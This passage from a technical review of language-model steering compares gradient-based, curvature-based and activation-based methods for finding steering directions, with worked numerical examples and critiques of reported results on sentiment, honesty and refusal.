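The share of the vector inside the subspace is almost the same as the 15.4% Gao and colleagues found, but here the part outside the subspace has most of the original vector's effect, or even a larger effect. The share of a vector's length in a subspace is therefore a poor guide to the share of its effect. The difference makes sense because Gao and colleagues chose directions by their influence on the measured score, while Shao and colleagues chose directions in which hidden states vary across tasks. A model can need those directions to answer correctly even if a particular steering vector's effect does not depend on them.

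Their experiments also show that adding just any vector from an important subspace isn't enough to restore correct answers. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the subspace turned 449 correct answers into wrong ones. Restoring the removed component at the first step of generation recovered 86% of them, while adding random vectors from the same subspace recovered 8%. The contrast was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, where random vectors recovered 36%. Restoring the component at every step recovered 100% in every model, but this is guaranteed because it recreates the original hidden states.

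Shao and colleagues checked whether their subspace affected only answer letters. Removing it lowered accuracy by 11.7 percentage points when the model answered "A" or "B", and by 10.9 points when it answered "Option A" or "Option B". The second format is a weak test because it still contains the letters. When they scored the full text of each option instead, accuracy fell by 7.8 points, 67% of the original drop, so most of the drop did not depend on the letters.

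## Perturbation experiments: how far the first-order prediction holds

The experiments so far used gradients to choose directions and then moved hidden states a finite distance along them. For a change e to a hidden state with gradient g, the first-order prediction is that the behaviour loss will change by g·e. Researchers can test this by making the change and comparing the measured change in loss with g·e.

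### Attribution patching

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced a method that uses this prediction to find which parts of a model matter for a behaviour. The method is a faster approximation of activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. In Nanda's main example, GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The other prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right completion. The behaviour loss is the difference between the logits of the two names.

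Activation patching needs a separate run for every value. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using

(value in the first run − value in the second run)·g,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that value in the second run. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. For every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster.

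In GPT-2 Small, the first-order estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but bad for whole hidden states and for the first feedforward block. Nanda attributes this to normalisation layers, which make the effect of a change depend on its size relative to the rest of the hidden state. Suppose the later computation divides the hidden state by its length and then uses only the second entry. Adding 3 to the second entry of (30, 0) changes the result by 0.0995, close to the first-order prediction of 0.1. Adding 3 to the second entry of (1, 0) changes it by 0.95, but the prediction is 3.

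Replacing a whole hidden state can add a change as long as the state itself. A steering vector may be much shorter, so the first-order prediction could still be accurate for steering even though it was inaccurate for replacing whole hidden states.

### Saturated attention

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) studied which important components attribution patching misses. They worried less about components it wrongly ranks as important, because a researcher can check the top-ranked components with real patches. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

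One cause of misses is attention that is already almost entirely on one token. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and the first has a score 6 higher than the second. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.9975. If a patch lowers the score difference by 8, that weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the first-order formula predicts a change of only −0.02, because the softmax's derivative at the starting point is about 0.0025.

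Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the computation after them. In the example, they would multiply the true change of −0.88 by the gradient with respect to the attention weight. The correction takes less computation than two forward passes, even when it covers every query and key (the vectors a head uses to compute its scores).

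A gradient matrix can miss the same effects. If a large step in some direction would switch a head's attention to another token, the gradients at ordinary hidden states may still have almost no component in that direction, which would leave it outside the dominant subspace. Scaling each gradient to length one doesn't fix this, because it multiplies every component of the gradient by the same factor.

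### Effects that cancel

Misses also occur when a component affects the output through several paths whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron's direct effect on the loss is 1.00 and its indirect effect, through a later layer, is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear formula overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

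Kramár and colleagues propose a remedy called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, leaving out of the count the pass that drops the neuron's own layer, since that pass gives 0. In a ten-layer model where one later layer carries the whole indirect effect, the ten estimates for our neuron would be 1.00 once, 0.01 eight times and 0 once. Their sum divided by nine is 0.12. This is close to the true value of 0.10 only by chance, but the neuron no longer looks negligible.

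To check whether cancellation was the cause, the researchers divided the direct effect by the total effect for three neurons whose ranks GradDrop had improved drastically. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

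Attribution patching still found the important components with less computation than any of the alternatives in the study. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of ordinary text. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because the cancellations were usually specific to one pair.

They also suggest bounding the size of any missed effect by patching random subsets of the components outside the top-ranked set. Random vectors from outside a dominant subspace provide a similar check. In the splitting experiments, these vectors hardly changed the models' answers. This makes a large missed effect less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a random vector is unlikely to point along any one rare direction.

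### Random changes to GPT-2

In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction for random changes. They mainly studied sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Training usually penalises the squared length of the error, which is a sensible way to preserve the model's behaviour only if errors of equal length do about equal harm.

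Olmo and colleagues added random vectors of various lengths inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's next-token loss. A vector's length was only weakly correlated with its effect, which could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on direction. The first-order prediction, |g·e|, generally had a stronger correlation with the effect, especially for smaller changes and at later layers.

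The lengths in each group varied roughly 14-fold, so this comparison was a fair test of length as a predictor. But the researchers used rank correlations, which measure only whether larger predictions go with larger effects. A formula that overestimated every change tenfold would get the same score, so this test supports using gradients to rank directions more than using them to predict effect sizes.

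They then built the gradient into the autoencoder, so that it favours dictionary entries with a large estimated effect on the loss when choosing which ones to use. On average, steering along the resulting directions raised the probability of their associated tokens more than five times as much as steering along directions from a standard autoencoder. The strongest directions from the two methods were about equally strong, and the gain came from having fewer directions that had no effect.

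Large steps were still not very selective. A step of length 100 along a direction associated with artificial intelligence shifted an average of 0.73 of the total probability to tokens outside the list of related words, compared with 0.90 for the corresponding direction from the standard autoencoder.

### Steering vectors at three strengths

Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test of the prediction for steering. For each validation prompt, they computed the gradient of the difference between two answer-letter logits and took its dot product with the steering vector. They then added the vector at three strengths and measured the actual change. The results are averages over four models and three pairs of labels.

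| Strength | Correlation | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.957 | 1.002 | 0.914 |
| 0.4 | 0.949 | 0.996 | 0.897 |
| 0.8 | 0.834 | 0.957 | 0.684 |

The slope is the actual change per unit of predicted change, and R² is the share of the variation in actual changes that the prediction explains. At 0.8, the strength used in the steering experiments, the prediction is right on average but leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

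Curvature explains some of this error but probably not all of it. An error from curvature grows with the square of the step, so doubling the strength should double the error relative to the prediction and roughly quadruple the unexplained share of the variation. But that share rose only from 8.6% to 10.3% between strengths of 0.2 and 0.4, and then to 31.6% at 0.8. Rounding error could account for the discrepancy, because it matters most when the step is small.

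The splitting results also test linearity. If the response were linear, the effects of the parts inside and outside the subspace would add up to the effect of the full vector, and they add up to 97% of it. Linearity holds less well for longer steps. Stretching the inside part to the length of the full vector would have raised its effect from 0.21 to about 0.55 if the response were linear, but the measured effect was 0.39. The effect is measured as a change in probabilities, which level off near 0 and 1, so the logits may have stayed closer to linear.

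These are favourable conditions for the formula. The vector enters late in the model, so relatively few layers can make the response nonlinear. The behaviour loss is a difference between logits, which is exactly linear in the normalised final hidden state. We shouldn't expect the same accuracy for an early layer or for the probability of a whole paragraph.

### Directions that change with the prompt

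The correlations in the table use a separate gradient for each prompt, while a steering vector v is the same for every prompt. To first order, adding αv changes the loss of a prompt with gradient g by αg·v. If g·v has the wrong sign for some prompts, steering will change their loss in the wrong direction at any strength. So steering can fail even when the linear approximation is accurate for every prompt.

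According to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, earlier work found that CAA has the opposite of its intended effect on 30% to 50% of inputs. Other work found that it is effective only within a narrow range of strengths. Differences in the gradient from input to input could explain the opposite effects, but only a nonlinear response could explain the narrow range.

How much the gradients differ between prompts depends on the behaviour. In the letter-reassignment tests of Gao and colleagues, CAA pushed towards the letter it was built to favour in 94% to 98% of test pairs. The hidden state seems to affect the choice of letter in much the same way for every prompt. The words that express a behaviour such as honesty vary with the question, so the gradients for it should vary more.

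One way to separate the two kinds of failure is to add the vector and then subtract it. If the response is linear, the two effects are equal and opposite. Effects of curvature have the same sign both times, since

L(h + e) ≈ L(h) + g·e + ½eᵀHe,

where H is the Hessian, and replacing e with −e changes only the middle term. Half the difference between the two effects therefore estimates g·e, and their average estimates the curvature term.

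### The steering Hessian

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* attributes the failures of CAA mainly to curvature. It studies the "steering Hessian", the matrix of second derivatives of the average behaviour loss with respect to the steering vector. The weights stay fixed, unlike in research on training, where the Hessian is taken with respect to the weights. The behaviour loss is the negative log-probability of one target token at the start of the reply, such as "Great" for positive sentiment or "I" for refusal (as in "I can't help with that").

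The researchers avoided computing this matrix in full. For any direction u, they could approximate the product Hu by computing the gradient at two nearby steering vectors:

Hu ≈ [∇L(v + 0.01u) − ∇L(v − 0.01u)] / 0.02.

Lanczos iteration then approximates the extreme eigenvalues and their eigenvectors from a series of such products. The researchers ran 40 iterations, averaging over 12 prompts each time, which took about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU. They kept the 15 eigenvectors whose eigenvalues were largest in absolute value and called them the sharp directions.

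They did this for three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), four behaviours (positive sentiment, honest disagreement with misconceptions, respectful replies to provocation, and refusal of harmful requests) and three layers each, giving 36 combinations. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest absolute eigenvalue, ranged from 50 to 3,727.

The exact condition numbers aren't very reliable, because forty iterations can't find the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix this large. In one test, the condition number rose from 766 to 1,488 as the number of iterations went from 20 to 80. The largest eigenvalues are more reliable. The first was between 1.7 and 12.3 times the sixteenth largest, with a median ratio of 4. The curvature therefore varies a lot between directions, but the eigenvalues usually don't drop sharply after the fifteenth.

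### Steering along the sharp directions

The sharp directions held about 1% to 5% of the squared length of the CAA vector. To test this part alone, the researchers rescaled it and added it at ten strengths from 0.25 to 5. They then computed

Δ = P(target token) − P(anti-target token)

at the start of the reply, where the anti-target token signals the opposite behaviour. They counted a prompt as steered the wrong way if Δ was negative. This happened for 53% to 100% of prompts, depending on the condition, and they concluded that the sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions.

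This conclusion is stronger than the measurements justify. Δ doesn't measure change from the unsteered model, so a prompt counts as steered the wrong way if the model already preferred the anti-target token and steering did nothing. Random vectors also scored between 60% and 86% in most conditions, and the sharp part scored no higher than 86% in 19 of the 36 conditions. The evidence is better for refusal in Qwen and for refusal and honesty in Llama, where the sharp part scored at least 97% in every layer tested.

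The test also moves the hidden state much further along the sharp directions than CAA does. A part with 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length has 10% to 22% of its length, so rescaling it to full length stretches it by a factor of about 4.5 to 10. A reversal at full length doesn't show that the part has the same effect at its original length.

The original CAA vectors gave a negative Δ for at least one model on three of the four behaviours, and for all three models on honesty. When the whole vector gives a negative Δ, a negative Δ from its part along the sharp directions doesn't show that those directions are the cause.

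The researchers argue that the flattest directions (those with the least curvature) contain the correct signal. At layer 20 of Llama, Δ for respectful replies was −0.010 with CAA and 0.390 with the rescaled flat part. But they also argue that later layers barely respond to movement along flat directions. If so, 0.390 could be close to the value without steering, and the result would be evidence that CAA does damage more than evidence of a hidden signal. Reporting Δ for the unsteered model would show whether this is the case.

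### Removing the sharp part

The results for longer text are more convincing. The researchers subtracted the sharp part from each CAA vector and did not rescale the remainder. They steered the models with the original and the reduced vectors, generated 50 replies of 80 to 150 tokens in each condition, and scored them with classifiers. The reduced vector did better than the original in all 25 conditions.

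The largest gains were in refusing harmful requests, at a strength of 5. Qwen refused 78% of them without steering, 36% to 44% with CAA, and 88% to 98% with the sharp part removed. Llama refused 62% without steering, 24% to 52% with CAA, and 74% to 76% with the sharp part removed. At one layer of Mistral, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. The reported gains in honesty were small, ranging from 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 200 prompts per condition.

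At layer 10 of Qwen, removing only the sharpest direction raised refusals from 44% to 90%. Removing more directions isn't always better. On honesty in Llama, removing five directions gave the highest score, which matched the unsteered model's, and removing 25 gave a worse score than CAA.

The researchers also reversed the sign of the CAA vector to see whether a simple sign error explained its failures on refusal. We can use their results for the add-and-subtract test:

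| Model and layer | Unsteered | CAA added | CAA subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 10 | 78% | 44% | 68% |
| Llama, layer 14 | 62% | 24% | 38% |

Steps of either sign lower the refusal rate. In Qwen, the average of the two changes is −22 percentage points, and half their difference is −12. In Llama, the figures are −31 and −7. Most of the drop therefore doesn't depend on the sign, as we would expect if the step is long enough to disrupt the model in either direction.

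Another test in the paper supports this reading. On harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a process in Linux, CAA at a strength of 1 raised Qwen's false refusals from 4% to 16%. At a strength of 2, Qwen fully refused 53% of these questions. So the vector did push Qwen towards refusing at the same layer, and the problem on harmful requests appeared at a strength of 5.

The KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions measures the disruption. In Llama, CAA at a strength of 3 produced a divergence of about 19 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability ratio of about 180 million. Removing the sharp part, which held 2.6% of the vector's squared length, made the divergence three to four times smaller.

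Removal may therefore help largely because it weakens an intervention that was too strong. The researchers didn't report whether scaling down the full CAA vector to give the same KL divergence would work as well. That comparison matters because scaling needs no Hessian. If removal still did better, the sharp directions would be worse than the rest of the vector for the same amount of disruption. The method of Wang and colleagues described earlier, which steers less in directions that disturb the whole prediction, gives some reason to expect that removal would do better.

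### How curvature can reverse an effect

The earlier example with three tokens shows how a step either way along a sharp direction can reduce the target's probability. Tokens A, B and C had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The first axis was the influential one for making A more likely, but the prediction as a whole was most sensitive along the second. At the final hidden state, this sensitivity equals the curvature of −log p(A), so the second axis is the sharpest.

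A step of length one in either direction along the second axis lowers the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.21. One direction moves probability to B and the other to C. If B is the anti-target, Δ falls from 0.25 to −0.57 after the step toward B and to 0.20 after the step toward C. A step of length one along the first axis raises the probability of A to 0.88.

At the final hidden state, after normalisation, the curvature of a target token's negative log-probability is never negative, so it can only make the token less likely than the first-order formula predicts. At earlier layers, the curvature can also be negative, although the researchers argue that the nonnegative part usually dominates. A difference between two logits has no curvature at the final hidden state.

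A direction can have both a large gradient and high curvature. For example, with only two possible tokens, the probability depends only on the difference between their logits, so the gradient and the direction of highest curvature lie along the same axis. Moving along this axis towards the target token always makes that token more likely, so high curvature alone doesn't cause a reversal.

### Carrying the effect or reversing it

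Gao and colleagues found that a small, output-sensitive part of a CAA vector produces nearly all its effect on answer letters. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* concludes that a small, sensitive part works against the intended effect. Both studies use instruction-tuned versions of the same Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, so the difference probably comes from how they define and test sensitivity.

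| | Gradient subspace | Sharp subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | first | second |
| Behaviour loss | difference between two letter logits | negative log-probability of one token |
| Prompts used to find it | up to 192 | 12 |
| Directions | 4 to 16 | 15 |
| Share of the CAA vector's squared length | 11% to 19% | about 1% to 5% |
| Small part tested alone | at natural and full length | only after rescaling |
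| Strength | 0.8 | 0.25 to 5 |
| Main outcome | change in letter probabilities | sign of Δ, and scores of longer replies |

The studies agree that a small part of a steering vector can account for most of the change in a model's output, but they disagree about whether that change is the intended one. Gao and colleagues found that this part pushed the model towards an answer letter and had little effect on the judgment the vector was meant to change. A sensitive part could therefore drive a multiple-choice score and also interfere with a longer reply.

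The choice of derivative matters most when the researcher removes the sensitive part. Removing the gradient subspace eliminates most of the first-order effect on the chosen loss by construction. If the gradient lies mostly outside the sharp subspace, removing that subspace instead may leave much of this effect in place while eliminating a source of disruption. This could explain why removal nearly eliminated the effect in one study and improved the outcome in the other.

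The difference in strength seems at least as important. At a strength of 0.8, the first-order formula was still right on average for letter logits. The generation tests of sharp removal used strengths of 3 and 5, where curvature should matter far more. Refusal rates fell whether the vector was added or subtracted, which also suggests that curvature matters.

Twelve prompts may also be too few to find directions that are sharp in general. Estimating 15 directions would take about 250 to 1,250 samples by the rule of thumb for gradients, although that rule wasn't designed for Hessians. When a model is confident, a single prompt may contribute only one or two sharp directions, so the 15 directions could mostly be specific to these 12 prompts. The gains on new prompts show that at least some of the directions generalise. One could test this further by computing the subspace from two separate sets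 of 12 prompts and comparing the results.

The choice of loss could matter too. When the researchers replaced the single target token with groups of six to eight tokens for and against the behaviour, the new sharp subspace had a cosine of 0.61 with the original. They describe this as robust, but a logit difference could still give quite different sharp directions.

To decide between these explanations, an experiment would compute both subspaces in the same model, at the same layer, from the same few hundred prompts. It would split the CAA vector into the part along the gradient subspace, the part along the sharp subspace and the remainder, and report how much the two subspaces overlap. It would then add and subtract each part at 0.1 to 5 times its natural length, and measure how the logit difference and longer replies change from those of the unsteered model.

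If the sharp part pushes the wrong way even at a strength of 0.1, its first-order effect has the wrong sign and the sharp directions oppose the behaviour. If it helps or does nothing at low strength but does harm at high strength with either sign, the reversal comes from overshooting. If the full vector at lower strength works as well as removing the sharp part at the same KL divergence, the main problem was that the original intervention was too strong.

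## Comparisons with directions found from activations

Most methods for finding influential directions use only the hidden states, without measuring how changes in them affect the output. The direction may be the difference between the average states of two groups, a principal component, or the weights of a trained classifier. A two-dimensional example shows how much these directions can differ from one another and from the gradient.

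### Variation, separation and sensitivity

Suppose hidden states have two entries, x₁ and x₂. Half of the states come from hostile passages and average (1, 1), and half come from friendly passages and average (−1, −1). Within each group, the entries are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The later layers turn the state into a behaviour loss L = 2x₁ − x₂.

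| Direction | Angle from the x₁ axis | Passages classified correctly | Change in L after a step of length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.6° | 54% | +1.99 |
| Mean difference | 45° | 58% | +0.71 |
| Best linear separator | 89.4° | 84% | −0.98 |
| Gradient | −26.6° | 52% | +2.24 |

The first principal component lies almost along x₁ because x₁ varies most, mainly for reasons unrelated to hostility. The mean difference points equally along x₁ and x₂. Dividing each entry of the mean difference by that entry's variance within the groups gives the best separator, which therefore relies almost entirely on x₂.

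The separator is by far the best detector of hostility. Hostile passages have a higher average L than friendly ones, but adding the separator lowers L because the later layers give x₂ a negative weight. The gradient raises L fastest but is barely better than chance at detecting hostility.

### Vectors trained through the model's output

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference between variation and sensitivity with two matrices. The variance matrix is the covariance of the hidden states, and its leading eigenvectors are the principal directions. The sensitivity matrix measures how much a small change to the hidden state alters the next-token probabilities. It averages the Fisher information matrix F over contexts, so it resembles the earlier matrix C = E[ggᵀ], except that the tokens are drawn from the model's predictions instead of being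 chosen as targets.

One study examined reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The researchers froze the original model and learned one vector for each of several layers. Adding these vectors at every token was meant to make the original model's predictions match those of the trained model. The experiments covered five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and tasks in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

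These vectors come from output gradients, since each training step uses the sum of the hidden-state gradients across all positions. We can therefore ask whether vectors that usefully change the output lie along the directions in which hidden states vary most.

In physics, chemistry, materials science and biology, the learned vectors had only about 1% to 2% of their squared length in the top tenth of the principal directions, compared with 10% for a randomly oriented vector. When Cai and colleagues forced the vectors into the top 30% of principal directions, the share in the top tenth rose to about 15%, compared with a third for a random vector within that 30%. This restriction didn't recover the gain in accuracy.

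Scale may partly explain this. If the output changed a lot per unit along an axis where hidden states vary widely, it would vary greatly across ordinary text. In the earlier example, multiplying one entry by ten shrinks its gradient and raises its variance a hundredfold.

Cai and colleagues caution that a small share of a vector's squared length can still account for a large share of its effect on the output. Suppose 2% of the squared length lies in the principal subspace, and the sensitivity matrix gives directions there a hundred times the weight of the others. If we ignore interactions between the two parts, the 2% accounts for 200/298, or 67%, of the predicted change in the output.

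They also measured the cosine between gradients at different tokens, which averaged about 0.019 at early and middle layers and 0.14 near the output. This average is roughly the squared length of the mean unit gradient, so one direction must capture at least 1.9% of the gradients' squared length at the earlier layers and at least 14% near the output, compared with less than 0.1% for a random direction. The true figures could be much higher, because opposite gradients cancel in a mean.

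A fixed vector worked worst near the output, even though gradients agree most there, so agreement between gradients is not enough to make a fixed vector work well. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved performance at all four late layers tested. A constant strength with the same number of parameters did not give this improvement. Cai and colleagues suggest that late in the model, too few layers remain to turn a fixed shift into an effect that suits the context.

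There is also more than one useful direction. Cai and colleagues trained a series of vectors, each perpendicular to all the previous ones. On a science test with the smallest model, the first vector gave an accuracy of 67.5% and the eighth gave 62.0%. So two methods may both work even if they find nearly perpendicular vectors.

The number of working vectors also does not measure how many dimensions the behaviour has. Suppose the ideal shift is always (1, 0) and the sensitivity matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The perpendicular vector (0, 1) still achieves half of the possible improvement, because the off-diagonal entries mean that the two shifts change the output in partly the same way.

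In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues removed the top tenth of the principal directions from the hidden-state gradients during reinforcement learning. This prevented the collapse that eventually occurred in ordinary training at every learning rate they tried. Removing random directions, or principal directions with less variance, gave results close to those of ordinary training. The part of the gradient along high-variance directions therefore seems to harm long training runs, but this may not hold for steering a fixed model.

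### Recursive feature machines

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, also take the top eigenvectors of averaged gradient products, but the gradients come from a different function. They train a separate predictor f to recognise a concept from a hidden state x, and then compute

M = the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training examples.

M, the average gradient outer product, has the same form as C, but computing it does not involve the language model's later layers. M shows which changes to a hidden state would alter the predictor's output, and the language model's output may respond quite differently to those changes.

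The full method, a recursive feature machine (RFM), repeats two steps:

1. Fit f by kernel regression, which predicts a label for x from a weighted sum over the training examples z. An example's influence falls off exponentially with its distance from x, √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)). M starts as the identity matrix.
2. Recompute M from the gradients of f.

Each round gives more weight to distances along the directions that most affect f's output. The top eigenvector of the final M becomes the steering vector for that layer. Beaglehole and colleagues needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

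If f is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, and the top eigenvector is the classifier's weight vector. In the example above, that vector would be the best separator, which detects hostility well and lowers L.

An RFM can also find an axis that linear methods miss. Suppose a concept is present whenever x₁ is far from zero in either direction. The mean difference is then zero, but the gradients of f still lie along the x₁ axis, and squaring keeps them from cancelling. This helps more with detection than with steering, because a fixed step along x₁ would move some states towards the concept and others away from it.

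The RFM's advantage in detection was modest. Using the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it was more accurate than linear regression on three of four hallucination tests, and linear regression was slightly more accurate on the fourth. The largest gap in the RFM's favor was 82.0% to 78.6%.

### Steering with activation directions

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compared RFM directions with logistic regression and mean differences. Their 11 tasks included translation, step-by-step reasoning, positive sentiment and refusal. They added each direction d at a fixed strength, and also at a strength that depends on the hidden state:

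new h = h + (c·h + b)d.

They learned c and b for each layer by lowering the next-token loss on ten example completions. This formula removes a single direction when b = 0 and c = −βd. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Direction | Strength | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | fixed | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Logistic regression | fixed | 55.1 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
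| Mean difference | fixed | 46.8 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 74.6 |
| Random | fixed | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| RFM | varying | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Logistic regression | varying | 58.9 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Mean difference | varying | 58.6 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 87.2 |
| Random | varying | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |

RFM is the best or joint best method for all four models with varying strength, but it is not the best for any of them at a fixed strength. Each average comes from 550 test prompts, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

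The rule for setting the strength matters more than the choice among the three methods. Averaged over the four models, the best and worst methods differ by about 2 points when the strength is fixed and 3 points when it varies. Letting the strength vary adds 8 to 13 points.

Successful steering along a direction is weak evidence that the direction represents a concept, because random directions can also steer the model. In Qwen, a random direction with varying strength did better than any of the three methods at a fixed strength. A random direction has a small cosine with the gradient, but a large enough coefficient can make up for that, and training c and b sets the coefficient using output gradients.

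Hsu and colleagues also tested whether directions that steer well can detect the concept. LoRA and ReFT, two fine-tuning methods, learn directions by lowering the next-token loss. On ten of the tasks in Qwen, LoRA and ReFT steered with accuracies of 78.8% and 76.8%, compared with 64.0% for RFM at a fixed strength. As detectors, their directions were right 70.6% and 68.9% of the time, averaged over all layers, while a random direction was right 66.4% of the time and RFM 96.1%. Similarly, in the two-dimensional example, the best direction for changing the output was a poor detector. But LoRA and ReFT also learn how strongly to act on each input, so their better steering may not come from the directions themselves.

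A larger benchmark shows how much the results depend on where the hidden states come from. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) used 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas and academic specialisms. To build each vector, they compared prompts with and without an opening instruction that invoked the concept. They took the hidden states from one of the four tokens that the chat format adds to the end of every prompt.

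With RFM directions in Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate was 26.6%, 39.9%, 49.3% or 61.3%, depending on which of the four tokens was used. Choosing, at each layer, the token with the most attention to the opening instruction raised the rate to 78.2%. Then training the predictor on the amount of attention instead of yes-or-no labels raised it to about 95%.

Davarmanesh and colleagues found that mean differences, PCA, and linear and logistic regression depend on the token in a similar way. They report that RFM gave the best overall results with the attention-based labels. Its lead is hard to separate from the effects of other choices in the method, because changing the token alone can more than double the success rate. A comparison that takes gradients at one position and activations at another would mostly measure the difference between the positions.

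### Measuring distance by the change in the output

The best separator in the two-dimensional example divides the mean difference by the variance. FishBack, the method of Wang and colleagues described earlier, instead divides the gradient q of a concept score by the sensitivity of the whole prediction. To raise the score by ρ, it takes the step

e = ρF⁻¹q / (qᵀF⁻¹q).

For example, let F = diag(1, 100), q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. The plain gradient step is e = (0.5, 0.5), which changes the prediction by ½eᵀFe = 12.6. The FishBack step is about (0.99, 0.01). It raises the score by the same amount but changes the prediction by only 0.50.

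The concept score in their experiments was itself a mean difference between final-layer activations for words such as "run" and "runs". They used the Jacobian to find which changes at an earlier layer would raise this score. The method therefore combines an activation direction with an output gradient.

Wang and colleagues adjusted the steering methods so that each gave the target verb form the same probability relative to the original form. They then measured off-target change as the KL divergence among all the other tokens. This table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target change to FishBack's. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers.

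| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Best of five steering methods, chosen for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack disturbed other tokens less than any of the alternatives, although its advantage over the plain gradient was not significant at the deepest layers of the two larger models. The comparison between the plain gradient and CAA is more relevant to gradient subspaces. The plain gradient seems to have done slightly better than CAA in GPT-2 and Llama, and worse in Qwen. This comparison is indirect, because each row includes only the cases in which that method and FishBack both reached the target. The plain gradient also had an advantage, since the researchers recomputed it for each prompt and after every step, while a CAA vector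 is fixed.

Measurements of F show that sensitivity for a single prompt can be concentrated in a small share of the available directions. In GPT-2 Small, the median effective rank of F was between 2% and 17% of the model's 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. At the early and middle layers of the larger models, it was below 0.2% of 4,096 dimensions, or about eight, although the approximation used for these models kept only 50 dimensions. The directions may differ between prompts.

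### Steering vectors from weight changes

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) start from an adapter, a small set of changes to a model's weights that produces a behaviour. They scale the adapter by s and differentiate the hidden state with respect to s, at s = 0. Their steering vector is the average of this derivative over many examples.

For a single weight matrix W with input x, the adapted output is (W + sΔW)x. Its derivative with respect to s is ΔWx, so the steering vector is ΔWx̄, where x̄ is the average input. If one step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η produced the adapter, then ΔW = −ηΣₜδₜxₜᵀ, where δₜ is the gradient with respect to the output at position t. The steering vector is therefore

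−η Σₜ (xₜ·x̄)δₜ,

a weighted sum of output gradients, with more weight on inputs that resemble the average. Real adapters come from many steps and have a limited rank, so in practice the connection to the average gradient is looser.

Kunda and colleagues prove that the error of the linear approximation grows at most with the square of s, at a rate that depends on the second derivatives. They also develop a way to combine adapters that keeps these derivatives small. They report more accurate control than existing activation steering methods, both for single behaviours and for combinations. This is some evidence for directions learned through the model's output, but they don't test whether decomposing a gradient matrix is a good way to find them.

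### Requirements and missing comparisons

The methods need different data and different access to the model.

| Method | What it needs | Backward passes through the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | two contrasting sets of examples | none |
| Principal components | hidden states, and a contrast to give the directions a meaning and a sign | none |
| Regression and RFM | examples with labels or scores | none |
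| Singular vectors of gradients | a differentiable behaviour loss | one for each gradient |
| Trained vectors | a teacher model or example completions | many, throughout training |
| FishBack | a differentiable concept score | several for each prompt being steered |
| First-order steering | a trained adapter | many, to train the adapter |

Activation methods are easiest to use when a person can label a behaviour but no simple loss describes it, such as sounding afraid of marriage. Gradients are a better fit when the behaviour is a specific choice between tokens, because the loss then measures the behaviour directly.

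The main comparisons by Hsu, Davarmanesh, Wang and their colleagues do not include the dominant subspace of a gradient matrix. Gao and colleagues compared the average gradient and the first singular vector with CAA, but scored them on the same letter logits they had used to compute the gradients. In their toxicity study, Singh and colleagues compared a gradient subspace with DETOX and EigenShift, but did not match the strength of the edits.

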